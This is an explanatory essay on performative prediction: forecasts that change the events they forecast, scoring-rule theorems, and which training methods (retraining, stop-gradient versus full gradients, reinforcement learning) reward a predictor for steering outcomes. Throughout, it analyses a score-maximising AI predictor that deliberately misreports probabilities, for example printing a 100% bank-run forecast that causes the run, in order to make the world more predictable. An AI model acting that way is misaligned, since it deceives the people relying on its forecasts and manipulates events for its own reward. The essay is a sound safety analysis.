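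Successive language models could form a slower loop of the same kind. People consult one model, act on its answers and write about what happened, and developers train the next model on that writing. Suppose this year's model forecasts a 90% chance of a run on the bank, the newspaper prints the forecast, and the bank fails. Next year's model will be trained on reports of the failure. It can't change those reports, but this year's model helped cause the failure.

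When a new model is trained on outcomes that an old model's forecasts changed, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner would call this learning rather than steering. The new model scores better by fitting the changed world, but the old model isn't rewarded for changing it because its training is over. The new model could still repeat a self-confirming forecast, since it may learn that banks of this kind usually fail without learning that they fail because of the forecasts.

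To avoid the problem in the ticker case, Byrnes suggests that people could ignore the system's guesses, or at least not act on them in ways that affect its data. Alternatively, they could tell the system which of its guesses they have seen, so that it can learn that the share price rose because people read the guess and bought. Archived news sometimes contains the same kind of information, since an article about a bank run may mention the forecast that set it off. How much this matters for language models depends on how much of their training text describes events that earlier models' forecasts changed. Byrnes shows how such a loop could work but does not estimate its size.

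### How developers train forecasting models

Some developers go further and use reinforcement learning to train language models specifically to forecast. The model receives a question, such as whether a court will rule for the plaintiff by June, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability p. A scoring rule compares p with the outcome z, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The developers then adjust the model to make better-scoring answers more likely. A common reward is −(p − z)², the negative of the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no event, this reward ranks forecasts exactly as the quadratic rule does.

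Rewarding a model for its forecasts of real events resembles Finnveden's set-up much more closely than next-word training does, because the reward depends on what happens. Developers usually avoid waiting for outcomes by asking the model to forecast events that have already resolved. They choose events from after its training text ends, which it knows little about. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies this approach to about 50,000 questions based on past news and 2,000 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

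*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about keeping forecasts separate from outcomes. Its training set has 5,120 questions dated between July 2024 and January 2025, and for each one the model is given only news from that date or earlier. A second language model, which the training leaves unchanged, uses later news to determine what happened. It is never given the forecasts, so a forecast that had no effect on the event cannot affect the recorded outcome by swaying the judge. Turtel and colleagues generated all the questions and outcomes before training started, and call the training "fully offline". The training improved the model's Brier score on a separate set of Metaculus questions by 27%. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026) uses the same method to forecast whether risks in companies' regulatory filings will materialise, again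 with events that had already resolved.

Terms in this field can suggest feedback where there is none. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes its model as learning "strictly online", a phrase that could also describe Finnveden's set-up. Here it means that the model goes through the questions once, in chronological order. The questions came from an existing record. There were 10,000 from the prediction market Polymarket, with known outcomes, and a further experiment added 100,000 generated by software. The paper also reports a profit of $52, compared with $39 for OpenAI's model o1, from hypothetical bets of one share on each of 1,265 test questions. These bets were made against recorded prices, so they could not have moved the market.

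A model can also take actions during training without affecting the events it forecasts. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model that searches the web, reads pages and looks up financial data before it answers. The reward shapes how the model searches, which affects the evidence it sees. The developers restricted its sources to those from before each question's cutoff date. All of the about 2,100 Polymarket questions had already resolved, so better searches could improve the model's forecasts but could not change the outcomes.

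*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trains a model on prediction-market prices instead of final outcomes, because a single outcome is a noisy guide to an event's probability. The model's forecasts can't change recorded prices, just as they can't change recorded outcomes. A live version would be more exposed to feedback, because traders who read a forecast can move the price even when nobody can affect the event. For example, a forecast about a court ruling could shift the market's odds without changing the judge's mind, and this kind of training rewards the model for matching those odds.

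### A system that waits for the future

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that does learn from open questions. At 20:00 each day it gathers 500 questions that should resolve the next day, and a language model searches the web and forecasts the answers. At 20:30 the next evening the system looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the model. It dropped about 36% of the questions because it could not find their answers on schedule. Over eight days of this training, three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

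By Byrnes's definition, FutureWorld's training is predictive learning, because the outcomes are still open when the model forecasts them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu et al. (2026), also distinguishes FutureWorld's open questions from the usual training on resolved events. But Han and colleagues do not report that anyone acted on the forecasts before the answers came in. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a certain day, and publishing that forecast would not change the temperature.

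If Han and colleagues posted the forecasts on a popular website at 20:00 and included questions about share prices, some outcomes might depend on what the model had forecast. Nothing in the training code would need to change. The grading would complicate the effect, because the system draws four forecasts for each question and grades all of them against the same outcome. If one of the four were published and changed the event, the system would grade the other three on the changed event too.

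### When the feedback step holds

The feedback step holds for a forecast when all of the following are true:

- The outcome is still open when the predictor gives the forecast.
- People, or programs that act for them, respond to the forecast before the outcome is settled.
- A different forecast would have given the outcome a different probability.
- The developers use that outcome to train the same predictor.

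The table applies these conditions to the set-ups above, to a forecasting service that never retrains its model, and to the newspaper with its bank.

| Set-up | Is the outcome open? | Does the forecast affect it? | Does it train the same predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word training on recorded text | No | No | Yes |
| A new model trained on text that an old model influenced | Open for the old model only | The old model's forecast may | No, it trains the successor |
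| Reinforcement learning on resolved questions | No | No | Yes |
| FutureWorld | Yes | No reported case | Yes |
| A forecasting service that never retrains its model | Yes | If clients act on it | No |
| The newspaper, if it retrains on what happens to the bank | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The conditions can also hold so weakly that feedback makes little practical difference. FutureWorld found answers to roughly 320 questions a day, or about 2,600 over eight days. If the events were close to even odds, chance alone would typically shift the share of "yes" outcomes by about one percentage point, so an influence of that size would be hard to tell from noise. At the bank, where printing 90% instead of 10% raises the true risk by 80 points, a few dozen outcomes would reveal the influence. Feedback is most likely to matter when many people act on the same forecast and copy one another, as they do in bank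 runs and financial markets.

Developers of forecasting models want people to act on the forecasts. Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, writes in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* that automated forecasting could improve decisions across the economy and in government. According to Han and colleagues, Mantic trained its model offline, on about 10,000 historical questions that had already resolved. But all four conditions could hold if such a company sold forecasts to clients who acted on them, then added the clients' resolved questions to the training data of a model it kept updating. *Future-as-Label*, by Turtel and colleagues, describes feedback loops during deployment as "under active exploration" but does not test any.

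## What would a predictor that maximises its score say?

Suppose the newspaper meets every condition for feedback. The predictor with the best possible average score would have a complete model of the reaction function f and would always print the forecast p that maximises S(p, f(p)). No existing system models f this well, and training might not produce such a predictor even if one could exist. But the ideal case has a definite answer, which differs from the one in the laboratory story.

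### The bank run, scored

The table gives the expected score of several announcements under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, calculated from the bank's reaction function.

| Announced probability of a run | True probability after the announcement | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 | −0.316 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | −0.673 |
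| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.878 | −0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 | −∞ |

Under the quadratic rule, the predictor maximises its score by forecasting that a run is certain. Printing that forecast raises the risk of a run to 94.6%, whereas a forecast of 10% would have left it at 10%. Even so, the forecast overstates the risk, because about one bank in nineteen survives the week after a forecast of certain failure.

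Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 100% risks an infinite penalty, so the predictor's best forecast is about a 97% chance that the bank will fail. The true chance is then just under 94%. Changing the rule makes the misreport smaller, but the bank will still probably fail.

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% tie, and the predictor breaks the tie by moving away from these fixed points. Exaggerating the danger lowers the chance of a quiet week to 5.4%, but the chance of a run stays at about 8% however calm the newspaper's forecast is. The best calm forecast under the quadratic rule is about 3%, and it scores less than a forecast that a run is certain.

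### Why a small lie pays

For an event with two outcomes and a true probability q, the quadratic score splits into two parts:

S(p, q) = [q² + (1 − q)²] − 2(p − q)².

The bracket is the score of an honest forecaster. It measures how predictable the event is, from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for an event that is certain to happen or certain not to. The second part is the penalty for misreporting. If the forecast can't change q, the forecaster controls only the penalty and does best by reporting honestly, but if q is f(p), the forecaster controls both parts. When the paper's forecast moves from 90% to 100%, the bracket rises from 0.82 to 0.898 and the penalty rises from 0 to 0.006.

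Oesterheld and colleagues extend this reasoning to every strictly proper rule by using a theorem that Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast of p. For a strictly proper rule, the graph of G is a curve that bends upwards everywhere. To find the score of a report p when the truth is q, draw the tangent to the curve at p and read off its height at q:

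S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

Now let the truth respond to the report. For smooth curves, the rate at which the expected score changes as the forecaster raises p is

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p).

The first term pushes the forecast towards the truth. The second pushes it in whichever direction moves the world towards probabilities where honest forecasts score better. At a fixed point, f(p) = p, so the first term is zero and only the second remains. In the bank example under the quadratic rule, the second term is about +1.02 at 90%, +0.49 at 60% and −0.64 at 10%. The predictor can therefore raise its expected score by shading each honest forecast slightly, upwards at 90% and 60% and downwards at 10%. For small shifts, the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the shift, while the gain from moving the world grows in proportion to it, so the gain exceeds the penalty when the shift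 is small enough.

The exceptions are fixed points where the second term is also zero. This happens if f is flat there, so that small changes in the forecast have no effect, or if G is flat there, which for the quadratic and logarithmic rules happens only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family, the probability is zero that any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 maximises the score. The probability distribution over the family has to be continuous over the possible values and slopes of f, so the result does not cover events such as rain, where f is flat by assumption.

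The theorem also does not cover forecasts that call an outcome certain. In Kosoy's example, announcing B makes B certain, so the announcement is perfectly honest and earns the highest possible score.

### One honest forecast is no protection

A predictor that maximises its score may not report a fixed point, even when there is only one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule and every p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function whose only fixed point is p but under which some dishonest forecast scores better than p. Using a predictor only for questions with a single, good fixed point is therefore a precaution that works if the predictor reports fixed points, but may fail if it maximises its score.

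The proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes true, so that f(p) = p. Because G bends upwards, some other forecast p′ scores better than the chosen fixed point p\*. The proof then weakens the forecast's influence slightly, so that for any forecast p other than p\*, f(p) is a little closer to p\* than p is. Now p\* is the only honest forecast, but the score of p′ has changed so little that p′ still beats p\*.

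For example, if f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, the only fixed point is 60%. An honest forecast of 60% has an expected quadratic score of 0.52. Announcing 100% makes the true chance 96% and raises the expected score to 0.92.

The predictor can even make an event unlikely when an honest forecast would have made it likely. Oesterheld and colleagues draw a reaction function whose only fixed point is 80%, meaning that no other forecast matches the true chance it produces. For forecasts below 80%, the true chance is only slightly higher than the forecast. If the predictor forecasts 0%, the true chance falls to 2.4%. This scores 0.952 under the quadratic rule, compared with 0.68 for the honest forecast of 80%.

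### How large the misreport can be

For a score-maximising forecast that lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two terms in the rate of change must cancel. Rearranging them gives the size of the misreport:

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p) / G″(p).

Under the quadratic rule, the right-hand side is f′(p)(p − ½), so the misreport is at most half the steepest slope of f, even for forecasts of 0 or 100%. For example, if raising the forecast by one percentage point moves the true chance by at most a tenth of a point, the forecast is wrong by at most five points. Under the logarithmic rule, the limit is about 0.22 times the steepest slope. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the general version for any number of outcomes, measuring error as the straight-line distance between the announced and true lists of probabilities.

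A second bound limits how far the forecast can be from the honest one. If the slope of f never exceeds some L below 1, there is only one fixed point, and its distance from the forecast is at most the first bound divided by 1 − L. The second bound is only about 11% larger than the first when L is 0.1, but it allows almost any forecast when L is close to 1, as the reversed outcome above illustrates.

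The first limit is a poor guide when influence is strong. With a straight-line reaction function, the worst misreport under the quadratic rule is 25 points, and it occurs when each point in the forecast moves the truth by half a point. Beyond that, the worst misreport shrinks because the truth follows the forecast more closely. In the example with a slope of 0.9, the announcement of 100% is wrong by four points but 40 points away from the only honest forecast. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find a small bias towards overconfidence and could easily miss a large effect on the world.

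To see what happens with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes under the quadratic rule. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and searched for the best-scoring forecast in each, stopping 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes. In the remaining 948, the mean distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, roughly the error from putting one outcome seven points too high and another seven points too low. The mean distance from the fixed point was 0.152. The medians were smaller, at 0.076 and 0.092, so a minority of large distances raised both means.

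The misreport correlated somewhat more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities on all five outcomes (0.41) than with a standard measure of influence (0.31). This fits the formula for two outcomes, in which the reward for misreporting increases with distance from 50%.

The averages depend heavily on how the simulation drew its reaction functions. Announcing that one of the five outcomes was certain produced a random set of true probabilities, so the simulated forecasts were typically very influential. Few real forecasts move events that much. The simulation shows that substantial misreports are common among strongly influential forecasts of this kind, but not how common such forecasts are.

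### Fining the forecaster

An employer who suspects an expert of misreporting might check her work and fine her. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* adds such audits to the drift and reversion models. The expected fine rises with the gap between her forecast and the undisturbed probability.

In the drift model, where α measures the forecast's pull on an undisturbed chance p₀, suppose that the expert's score is minus the squared error and her expected fine is k/2 times the squared gap. Her best forecast is then

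p₀ + α(2p₀ − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α),

cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. (The formula requires k to be greater than 4α − 2.) Take an undisturbed chance of 30% and α of one half. With no fine, the expert announces 0%, and the true chance falls to 15%. If k is 2, she announces 20%, and if k is 20, she announces 29%.

A heavier fine brings her closer to 30% but never all the way. Chan proves this for every strictly proper rule with smooth scores and for both models, unless the undisturbed chance is 0, 50% or 100%. As before, this is because the expected fine for a small lie grows with the square of the lie, while the gain grows in proportion to it.

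The expert exaggerates in the drift model but understates in the reversion model. The candidate whose undisturbed chance is 90% has only one fixed point, at about 78%. An expert who maximises the quadratic score and faces no fine would announce about 70%, and the candidate's true chance would then be about 83%. Playing down the lead keeps the candidate's supporters voting, which makes the result more predictable than an honest forecast would.

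Unlike Oesterheld and colleagues, Chan considers an expert honest if she reports the undisturbed chance, even if publishing it makes it wrong. He suggests paying her a fixed salary and fining her only for departures from the undisturbed chance, so that she has no reason to report anything else. In the election, she would therefore publish the forecast that makes itself wrong. Chan acknowledges that auditing the expert requires some knowledge of the probability she was hired to estimate, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

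### Better rules for two outcomes, but not for three

Another remedy is to choose a scoring rule that keeps the misreport small. The misreport equals the slope of f times G′(p)/G″(p), and the designer of the scoring rule chooses G. If she chooses the exponential G(p) = e^(Kp), that ratio is 1/K for every forecast, so given a limit on the slope of f, she can make the misreport as small as she likes by making K large enough. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this works for any event with two outcomes.

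At the bank, a K of 50 would lower the highest-scoring forecast from 100% to about 93%, with a true chance of about 92%. The predictor would be nearly honest, but it would still cause the run. An exponential rule gives the highest scores to honest forecasts of high probabilities, so the predictor would favour the highest fixed point. Under the mirror-image rule, which gives the highest scores to honest forecasts of low probabilities, it would favour the fixed point at 10%. Someone who knew which outcome was desirable could choose the rule accordingly, but she would then be using the predictor to bring about that outcome.

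The repair also has a practical drawback. With a K of 50, an error of a given size is penalised about 22,000 times as heavily when the true chance is 60% as when it is 40%. Training under this rule would give a model very little incentive to be accurate in the 40% case. Oesterheld and colleagues show that any rule that guarantees nearly honest forecasts, exponential or not, must penalise errors much more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted misreport shrinks.

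With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule ensures that the honest forecast has the best expected score. Suppose the paper forecasts whether the bank will survive alone, be bought by a rival or fail, and that the honest forecast is 60%, 20% and 20%. Under the quadratic rule, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.44. The predictor instead announces 60%, 25% and 15%. This reassures depositors, because a sale looks more likely, and the true probabilities become 62%, 19% and 19%. The announcement is wrong about all three, but its expected score is higher, at 0.451.

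The predictor gained by moving some probability between the two unlikely outcomes. A small move loses it almost no score, because the honest score hardly changes in that direction. With two outcomes, the forecast can only go up or down, so any sizeable misreport moves it along the curve G, and the designer can make G bend sharply enough to penalise the misreport. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and lines of equal honest score run across it like contour lines on a map.

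Oesterheld and colleagues use these lines to prove that the repair is impossible. For any proper rule, they construct a reaction function in which moving the forecast along a contour line shifts the true probabilities towards values where an honest forecast scores better. The predictor gains from this shift, and the rule barely penalises it for reporting a forecast to one side of the truth. A designer can change the rule to remove the incentive in one example, but the new rule has its own contour lines, so the same construction works against it. If she knows only a limit on the forecast's influence, the tightest bound she can guarantee on the misreport shrinks no faster than that limit.

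These results concern a single predictor graded by its own score. Designers could also score several predictors against one another, which changes the incentives.

### When predictable outcomes win

The parable's image of the boot depends on the idea that a forecaster graded on accuracy prefers a predictable world. For a score-maximising predictor, this is roughly right under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, as long as the forecast can influence how predictable the event is. The predictor then accepts some inaccuracy to make the event more predictable, and stops when further misreporting would lower its score more than the added predictability would raise it.

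The preference comes from the scoring rule, so a different rule can change it. An exponential rule that rewards high probabilities most gives an honest 50% a higher score than an honest 5%. A predictor graded by that rule would prefer a 50% chance of a run to a 5% chance, and it would push the bank towards a run even if that made the week harder to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under any strictly proper rule, if one fixed point is a weighted average of others, at least one of those others scores better. At the bank, 60% lies between 10% and 90%, so no strictly proper rule can make it the best of the three.

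The predictor also compares only the outcomes of different forecasts and doesn't consider publishing none. In the election example, its forecast leaves the candidate with an 83% chance of winning. That is more predictable than the 78% chance that follows an honest forecast, but less predictable than the 90% chance she would have had with no forecast. So a score-maximising predictor can make the world less predictable than it would have been if the predictor had published nothing.

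### Self-consistency and selection come apart

A predictor that maximises its score carries out the selection step of the six-step argument but skips the self-consistency step, so its forecasts are generally not fixed points. It steers events, often more strongly than the argument implies.

The two steps are completely separate in the levee town. No forecast there is correct, but a forecast of 50% gets the best quadratic score. After that forecast, the town reinforces the levee and the risk falls to 20%.

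A score-maximising predictor compares S(p, f(p)) for every p, so it scores each forecast against the world that forecast would produce. A different kind of predictor holds the world fixed at q while it chooses the p that maximises S(p, q), and the world responds only afterwards. This second predictor can settle only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

Suppose the newspaper in the bank example is printing a forecast of 90%. If the predictor treats the risk as fixed at 90%, switching to 100% would lower its expected score from 0.82 to 0.80, so it keeps its forecast. If it accounts for the extra panic that a 100% forecast would cause, which raises the risk to 94.6%, the same switch raises its expected score to 0.892. A predictor that was already printing 100% and treated the risk as fixed at 94.6% would lower its forecast to 94.6%.

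Oesterheld and colleagues describe the contrast as a game between two players. One chooses the forecast p and wants it to match q, while the other chooses q and wants it to match f(p). If they move at the same time, the game is in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing only their own number, exactly when p is a fixed point and q equals p. If the forecaster moves first and knows how the other will respond, she chooses the score-maximising forecast instead. Some common training procedures resemble the simultaneous version, and under suitable conditions they settle on fixed points. Where they start determines which fixed point they reach, which may not be the one with the best score.

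### Beliefs that change the facts

The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined the same choice in 2013, in work on *epistemic decision theory*. This is the study of which degrees of belief a person would choose, if she could choose them, in order to be as accurate as possible. Greaves considered cases where the truth depends on the belief.

In one of her cases, Alice hopes for a promotion, but her insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. If she believes to degree x that she will be promoted, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Only a belief of 50% matches the chance it produces, and that belief also maximises her expected quadratic score. The two approaches agree here because the expected score for an honest report is flat at 50%, so a small misreport gains her nothing.

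In another case, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence. Every degree of belief is therefore a fixed point, and Bob can keep whatever confidence he has if he only aims to match his belief to the facts. To maximise his score, he must be certain either that he will clear the gap or that he will fall, and both score equally well.

Greaves's hardest case involves Emily, who can plainly see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she believes to degree x that the first child is there, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. If she is certain that the first child isn't there, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too.

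Emily's expected total quadratic score for the eleven children is 6 if she accepts what she sees, with 1 for the visible child and 0.5 for each of the others. It is 9 if she denies what she sees, with −1 for the visible child and 1 for each of the others. Maximising accuracy therefore requires an obviously false belief. Holding the children's behaviour fixed gives the ordinary answer, that she should believe in the visible child and be undecided about the rest.

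Greaves compares several decision theories, including *evidential* theory, which counts everything a choice gives evidence for, and *causal* theory, which counts only what the choice causes. Oesterheld and colleagues link score-maximising forecasts to evidential theory. They link fixed points to a version of causal theory in which the agent deliberates until its choice still looks best given that it has made it. This second link holds only if the agent regards its forecast as evidence about the outcome and not as one of its causes.

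At the bank, the printed forecast causes the run, so a predictor that weighed all the causal effects of its forecast would print 100%, just as an evidential one would. Counting only causal effects doesn't solve Emily's problem either, because her belief causes the children to come out. The result in both cases depends on whether the comparison includes the effect of the forecast.

The laboratory story assumes both approaches. Its predictor must output a fixed point, which fits a predictor that matches its forecast to a world held fixed, and it picks the fixed point with the best score, which fits one that counts its own effect on the world. To get both, something besides the score would first have to rule out dishonest forecasts. For instance, developers might discard every predictor whose stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies, then keep the best-scoring predictor that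 remained. The parable's thought about the boot needs only a predictor that counts its own effect, and its forecasts can bring about the predictable world without being exactly true.

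## Which learning methods drift towards self-confirming forecasts?

The procedure developers choose for updating a predictor after each batch of outcomes largely determines whether it treats the world as fixed or accounts for its own effect. Developers rarely decide this directly. From here on, we assume that the newspaper uses feedback training.

### Retraining on the latest outcomes

The simplest procedure is to refit the model to the latest data. The newspaper prints the same forecast p for many similar banks, the developers measure the fraction that suffer a run, and that fraction, f(p), becomes the next forecast.

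A forecast that starts at 50% falls to 47.6%, 44.6% and then 41.0%, and is within one percentage point of 10% after eleven rounds. One that starts at 70% rises to 71.8%, 73.8% and then 75.9%, and is within one percentage point of 90% after twelve. Maxwell's operators, who kept asking their machine the same question, would see the same sequences of forecasts without any training.

The starting point determines where the sequence ends, regardless of score. If the highest fixed point were again 95%, where an honest forecast scores better than one of 10%, retraining from 50% would still fall to 10%, because the procedure never compares the two scores.

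Near a fixed point, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining error by the slope of f. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so errors shrink there. At 60% it is about 1.2, so errors grow. All three forecasts are performatively stable, since each is the best forecast for the outcomes it produces. But after any small disturbance, retraining moves the forecast away from 60%.

Kehrenberg and colleagues set out the conditions under which repeated retraining is sure to reach a single stable model. The loss must be smooth and curve upwards strongly enough, and the data must not respond too strongly to changes in the model. For one probability graded by squared error, this means the slope of f must stay below some limit less than 1. The bank example fails this condition, and retraining there can settle on either of two forecasts. Neural networks usually fail the condition on the loss.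 For that case, the survey reports weaker results that guarantee only an approximately stable model.

If a forecast defeats itself, retraining may never settle, as in the earlier example of f(p) = 1 − p. A developer who moved the forecast only a tenth of the way towards the latest frequency each time would reach 50%, the only correct value.

In the bank example, the forecast's starting point probably depends on old records. If the developers first train the system offline on years in which 10% of weeks brought a run, the forecast starts at 10% and stays there. If the records come from a banking crisis in which 70% of weeks brought a run, feedback training raises the forecast from 70% to 90%. The forecasts would then bring back the panic even if the crisis had ended before the newspaper printed any of them.

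### Two ways to compute a gradient

Developers usually train large models in small steps. At each step, they compute the *gradient*, which describes how the score would change if each of the model's internal numbers changed slightly, and adjust the numbers in the direction that improves the score. For the newspaper, it matters whether the gradient includes the effect of the depositors' response.

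Ordinary training ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. The developers compute the gradient after the outcome has been recorded, by working out how a slightly different forecast would have scored against that same outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues call this a stop-gradient objective, after a software command that makes a program treat a quantity as constant. If f(p) is the probability of the event when the forecast is p, the average push on the forecast under the quadratic rule is 4(f(p) − p), which is zero exactly at the fixed points, where f(p) = p.

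If the gradient includes the forecast's effect on the outcome, it has a second term, (4p − 2)f′(p), which pushes the forecast towards making the outcome more predictable, just as maximising the score does. The table gives the average push at several forecasts in the original bank example. A positive number means that training raises the forecast.

| Current forecast | Outcome held fixed | Effect of the forecast included |
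|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.22 | −1.02 |
| 50% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 55% | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| 70% | +0.07 | +0.97 |
| 90% | 0 | +1.02 |

From a starting forecast of 55%, the gradient that holds the outcome fixed lowers the forecast to 10%, and the bank probably survives. The gradient that includes the forecast's effect raises it to 100%, the score-maximising forecast, and the bank probably fails. But from 50%, the second gradient also lowers the forecast, stopping at about 3%, although 100% would score better. A gradient depends only on the scores of neighbouring forecasts, so the starting point matters even when the method counts the forecast's effect.

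The second gradient also needs information that ordinary training doesn't collect. If the newspaper has only printed 10%, its records don't show how depositors would respond to 90%. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a lack of coverage in data that a single model generated. To learn the slope of f, the developers would have to vary the forecasts or already have a good model of the depositors.

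Some researchers in performative prediction build such methods deliberately because they want the lowest loss. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat stability mainly as a stand-in for optimality that is easier to reach and check. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stability to optimality for safety reasons. A predictor trained with the outcome held fixed reports what it believes, and the fixed point it reaches depends on where training began rather than on a search for the best score. They add that such training may fail to converge, and that the trained model might pursue a different objective on new questions.

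*No-regret learning* involves the same choice. It judges a forecaster by her regret, meaning how much better she could have done. If the alternatives are graded on the outcomes that her own forecasts produced, a newspaper that always prints 10% has zero regret. If each alternative is graded on the outcomes it would itself have produced, the newspaper's regret is 0.072 per forecast, because it could have printed 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under the first standard, average regret goes to zero over time exactly when average prediction error does. Under the second, it goes to zero only for forecasters who approach the score-maximising forecast.

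### Forecasts drawn at random

In the paper's examples so far, the machine outputs a probability. Kosoy argues that when a machine is asked for something long, such as the text of the next president's inaugural speech, it would make more sense for it to draw one example at random from its distribution, because it couldn't list the probability of every possible speech and the single most likely speech might be very atypical.

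Her two-outcome model, in which A follows 99% of A announcements and B follows every B announcement, describes such a machine. If it announces B in a share x of the rounds, B happens in a share

x + 0.01(1 − x).

This is a reaction function like the bank's, except that it is a straight line with only one fixed point, at x = 1. The machine moves its estimate towards the frequency it observes, as in retraining, so it ends up announcing B every time.

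But the drift can be extremely slow. If the machine gives every past round equal weight, each new round changes its estimate less than the last. To halve the average share of A announcements, it would need about 10³⁰ times as many rounds as it had already seen. If it moved its estimate 1% of the way towards each new outcome, halving would take about 7,000 rounds. And if announcing A produced A only half the time, the machine that weighs all rounds equally would need only four times as many rounds. Kosoy's result concerns where the process ends, and a real system might be retired long before then.

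The argument that led interstice to withdraw the laboratory story's central claim appears to count against such a drift. Suppose a model can forecast either of two futures, each forecast always brings about its own future, and the model currently gives the first 70% of the time and the second 30%. Training adjusts the model to match what it observes, which is the same 70/30 split. The model may learn to describe the first future better, but nothing in this training favours forecasting the second more often, even if the second is easier to describe well. At most, the shares would wander at random.

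Both results follow from the same equation. Let a be the chance that forecast A comes true and b the chance that forecast B does, with the other outcome occurring whenever a forecast fails. If the model gives forecast B in a share x of cases, the observed share of B exceeds x by

(1 − a)(1 − x) − (1 − b)x.

The first term counts A forecasts that led to B, and the second counts B forecasts that led to A. In Kosoy's model only A forecasts fail, so the share of B forecasts keeps growing. In interstice's example neither kind fails, so both terms are zero and no mixture changes. The drift depends on how reliably each forecast confirms itself. The difficulty of computing a forecast doesn't appear in the equation.

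If both forecasts sometimes fail, the system continues to make both in the long run. Suppose the laboratory's system outputs one sampled story about Alice and, as before, forecasts of a denunciation come true 95% of the time and forecasts of support 80%. A system that matches its forecasts to the frequencies it observes will eventually forecast a denunciation in 80% of cases, whereas selection would lead it to do so in all of them. The drift favours the more reliable forecast but eliminates the other only if the more reliable one never fails.

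Difficulty could still matter indirectly. If the model describes Alice's support so clumsily that Bob doesn't believe it, the forecast fails more often and gets less weight. interstice also expects simpler fixed points to get more weight, because learning methods tend to favour simple patterns, and thinks the result might look odd. But this bias towards what is easy to learn doesn't push the world towards a better score.

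### Could training improve a search inside the model?

Before withdrawing the claim, interstice defended it by arguing that a predictor that does well under feedback must contain some computation that finds fixed points. Training shapes that computation along with the rest of the model, so training should favour computations that find high-scoring fixed points.

A commenter replied with an algorithm that doesn't behave this way. It starts with an arbitrary candidate for a reflective oracle, the device that answers questions about programs that consult it. The algorithm simulates a million worlds that use the candidate's answers, works out which answers would have been correct in those worlds, and moves the candidate 1% of the way towards them. It repeats this about 10,000 times.

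In the commenter's example, a single number between 0 and 1 describes the candidate, and two self-consistent oracles can attract it, one with a better expected score than the other. The candidate starts at 0.5, where the simulated worlds make the answer at 1 correct, so it moves to 0.505. Each later step moves it in the same direction, and it ends up very close to 1, the oracle with the worse expected score.

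interstice objected that reflective oracles are an unusual case, because their loss resembles a count of right and wrong answers and is almost the same at every fixed point. The example doesn't prove that no neural network would develop a search for high-scoring fixed points. But it shows that a method can find fixed points by repeated correction without favouring the better ones, and the bank's retraining sequence does the same.

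The argument about an inner search is stronger for some training methods than for others. A gradient that holds outcomes fixed doesn't reward an inner search for picking a future that is easy to predict, because it compares forecasts only against the outcome that occurred. Developers do favour such a search if they train many models, give each its own set of banks to forecast, and keep the model with the best record.

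### Methods that reward a forecast's effects

Random search is the simplest method that drifts towards self-confirming forecasts. The developers generate many sets of internal settings, test each on outcomes that followed its own forecasts, and keep the best. At the original bank, with enough candidates and enough data, they would find a model that prints 100%. They could find it without knowing why it scored well, and without the model representing the reason internally.

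Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, although it improves one model gradually. In the common *policy gradient* form, the model draws a forecast at random, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat forecasts that scored above average. Suppose the newspaper's model prints 10% half the time and 100% half the time. The second forecast scores better on average, so the model shifts towards 100%. The update depends on the whole score, whether the forecast earned it by describing the world well or by changing it. Oesterheld and colleagues make the same point about methods that estimate the average score of each possible forecast and then choose the forecast with the highest estimate.

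interstice agreed that reinforcement learning would produce the effect but thought it a perverse way to train a predictor, since it discards the detailed information in each outcome and so learns slowly. The teams that now train language models this way rely almost entirely on resolved questions. If a team used the same method on live questions whose outcomes depended on the forecasts, it could reward influence as well as accuracy.

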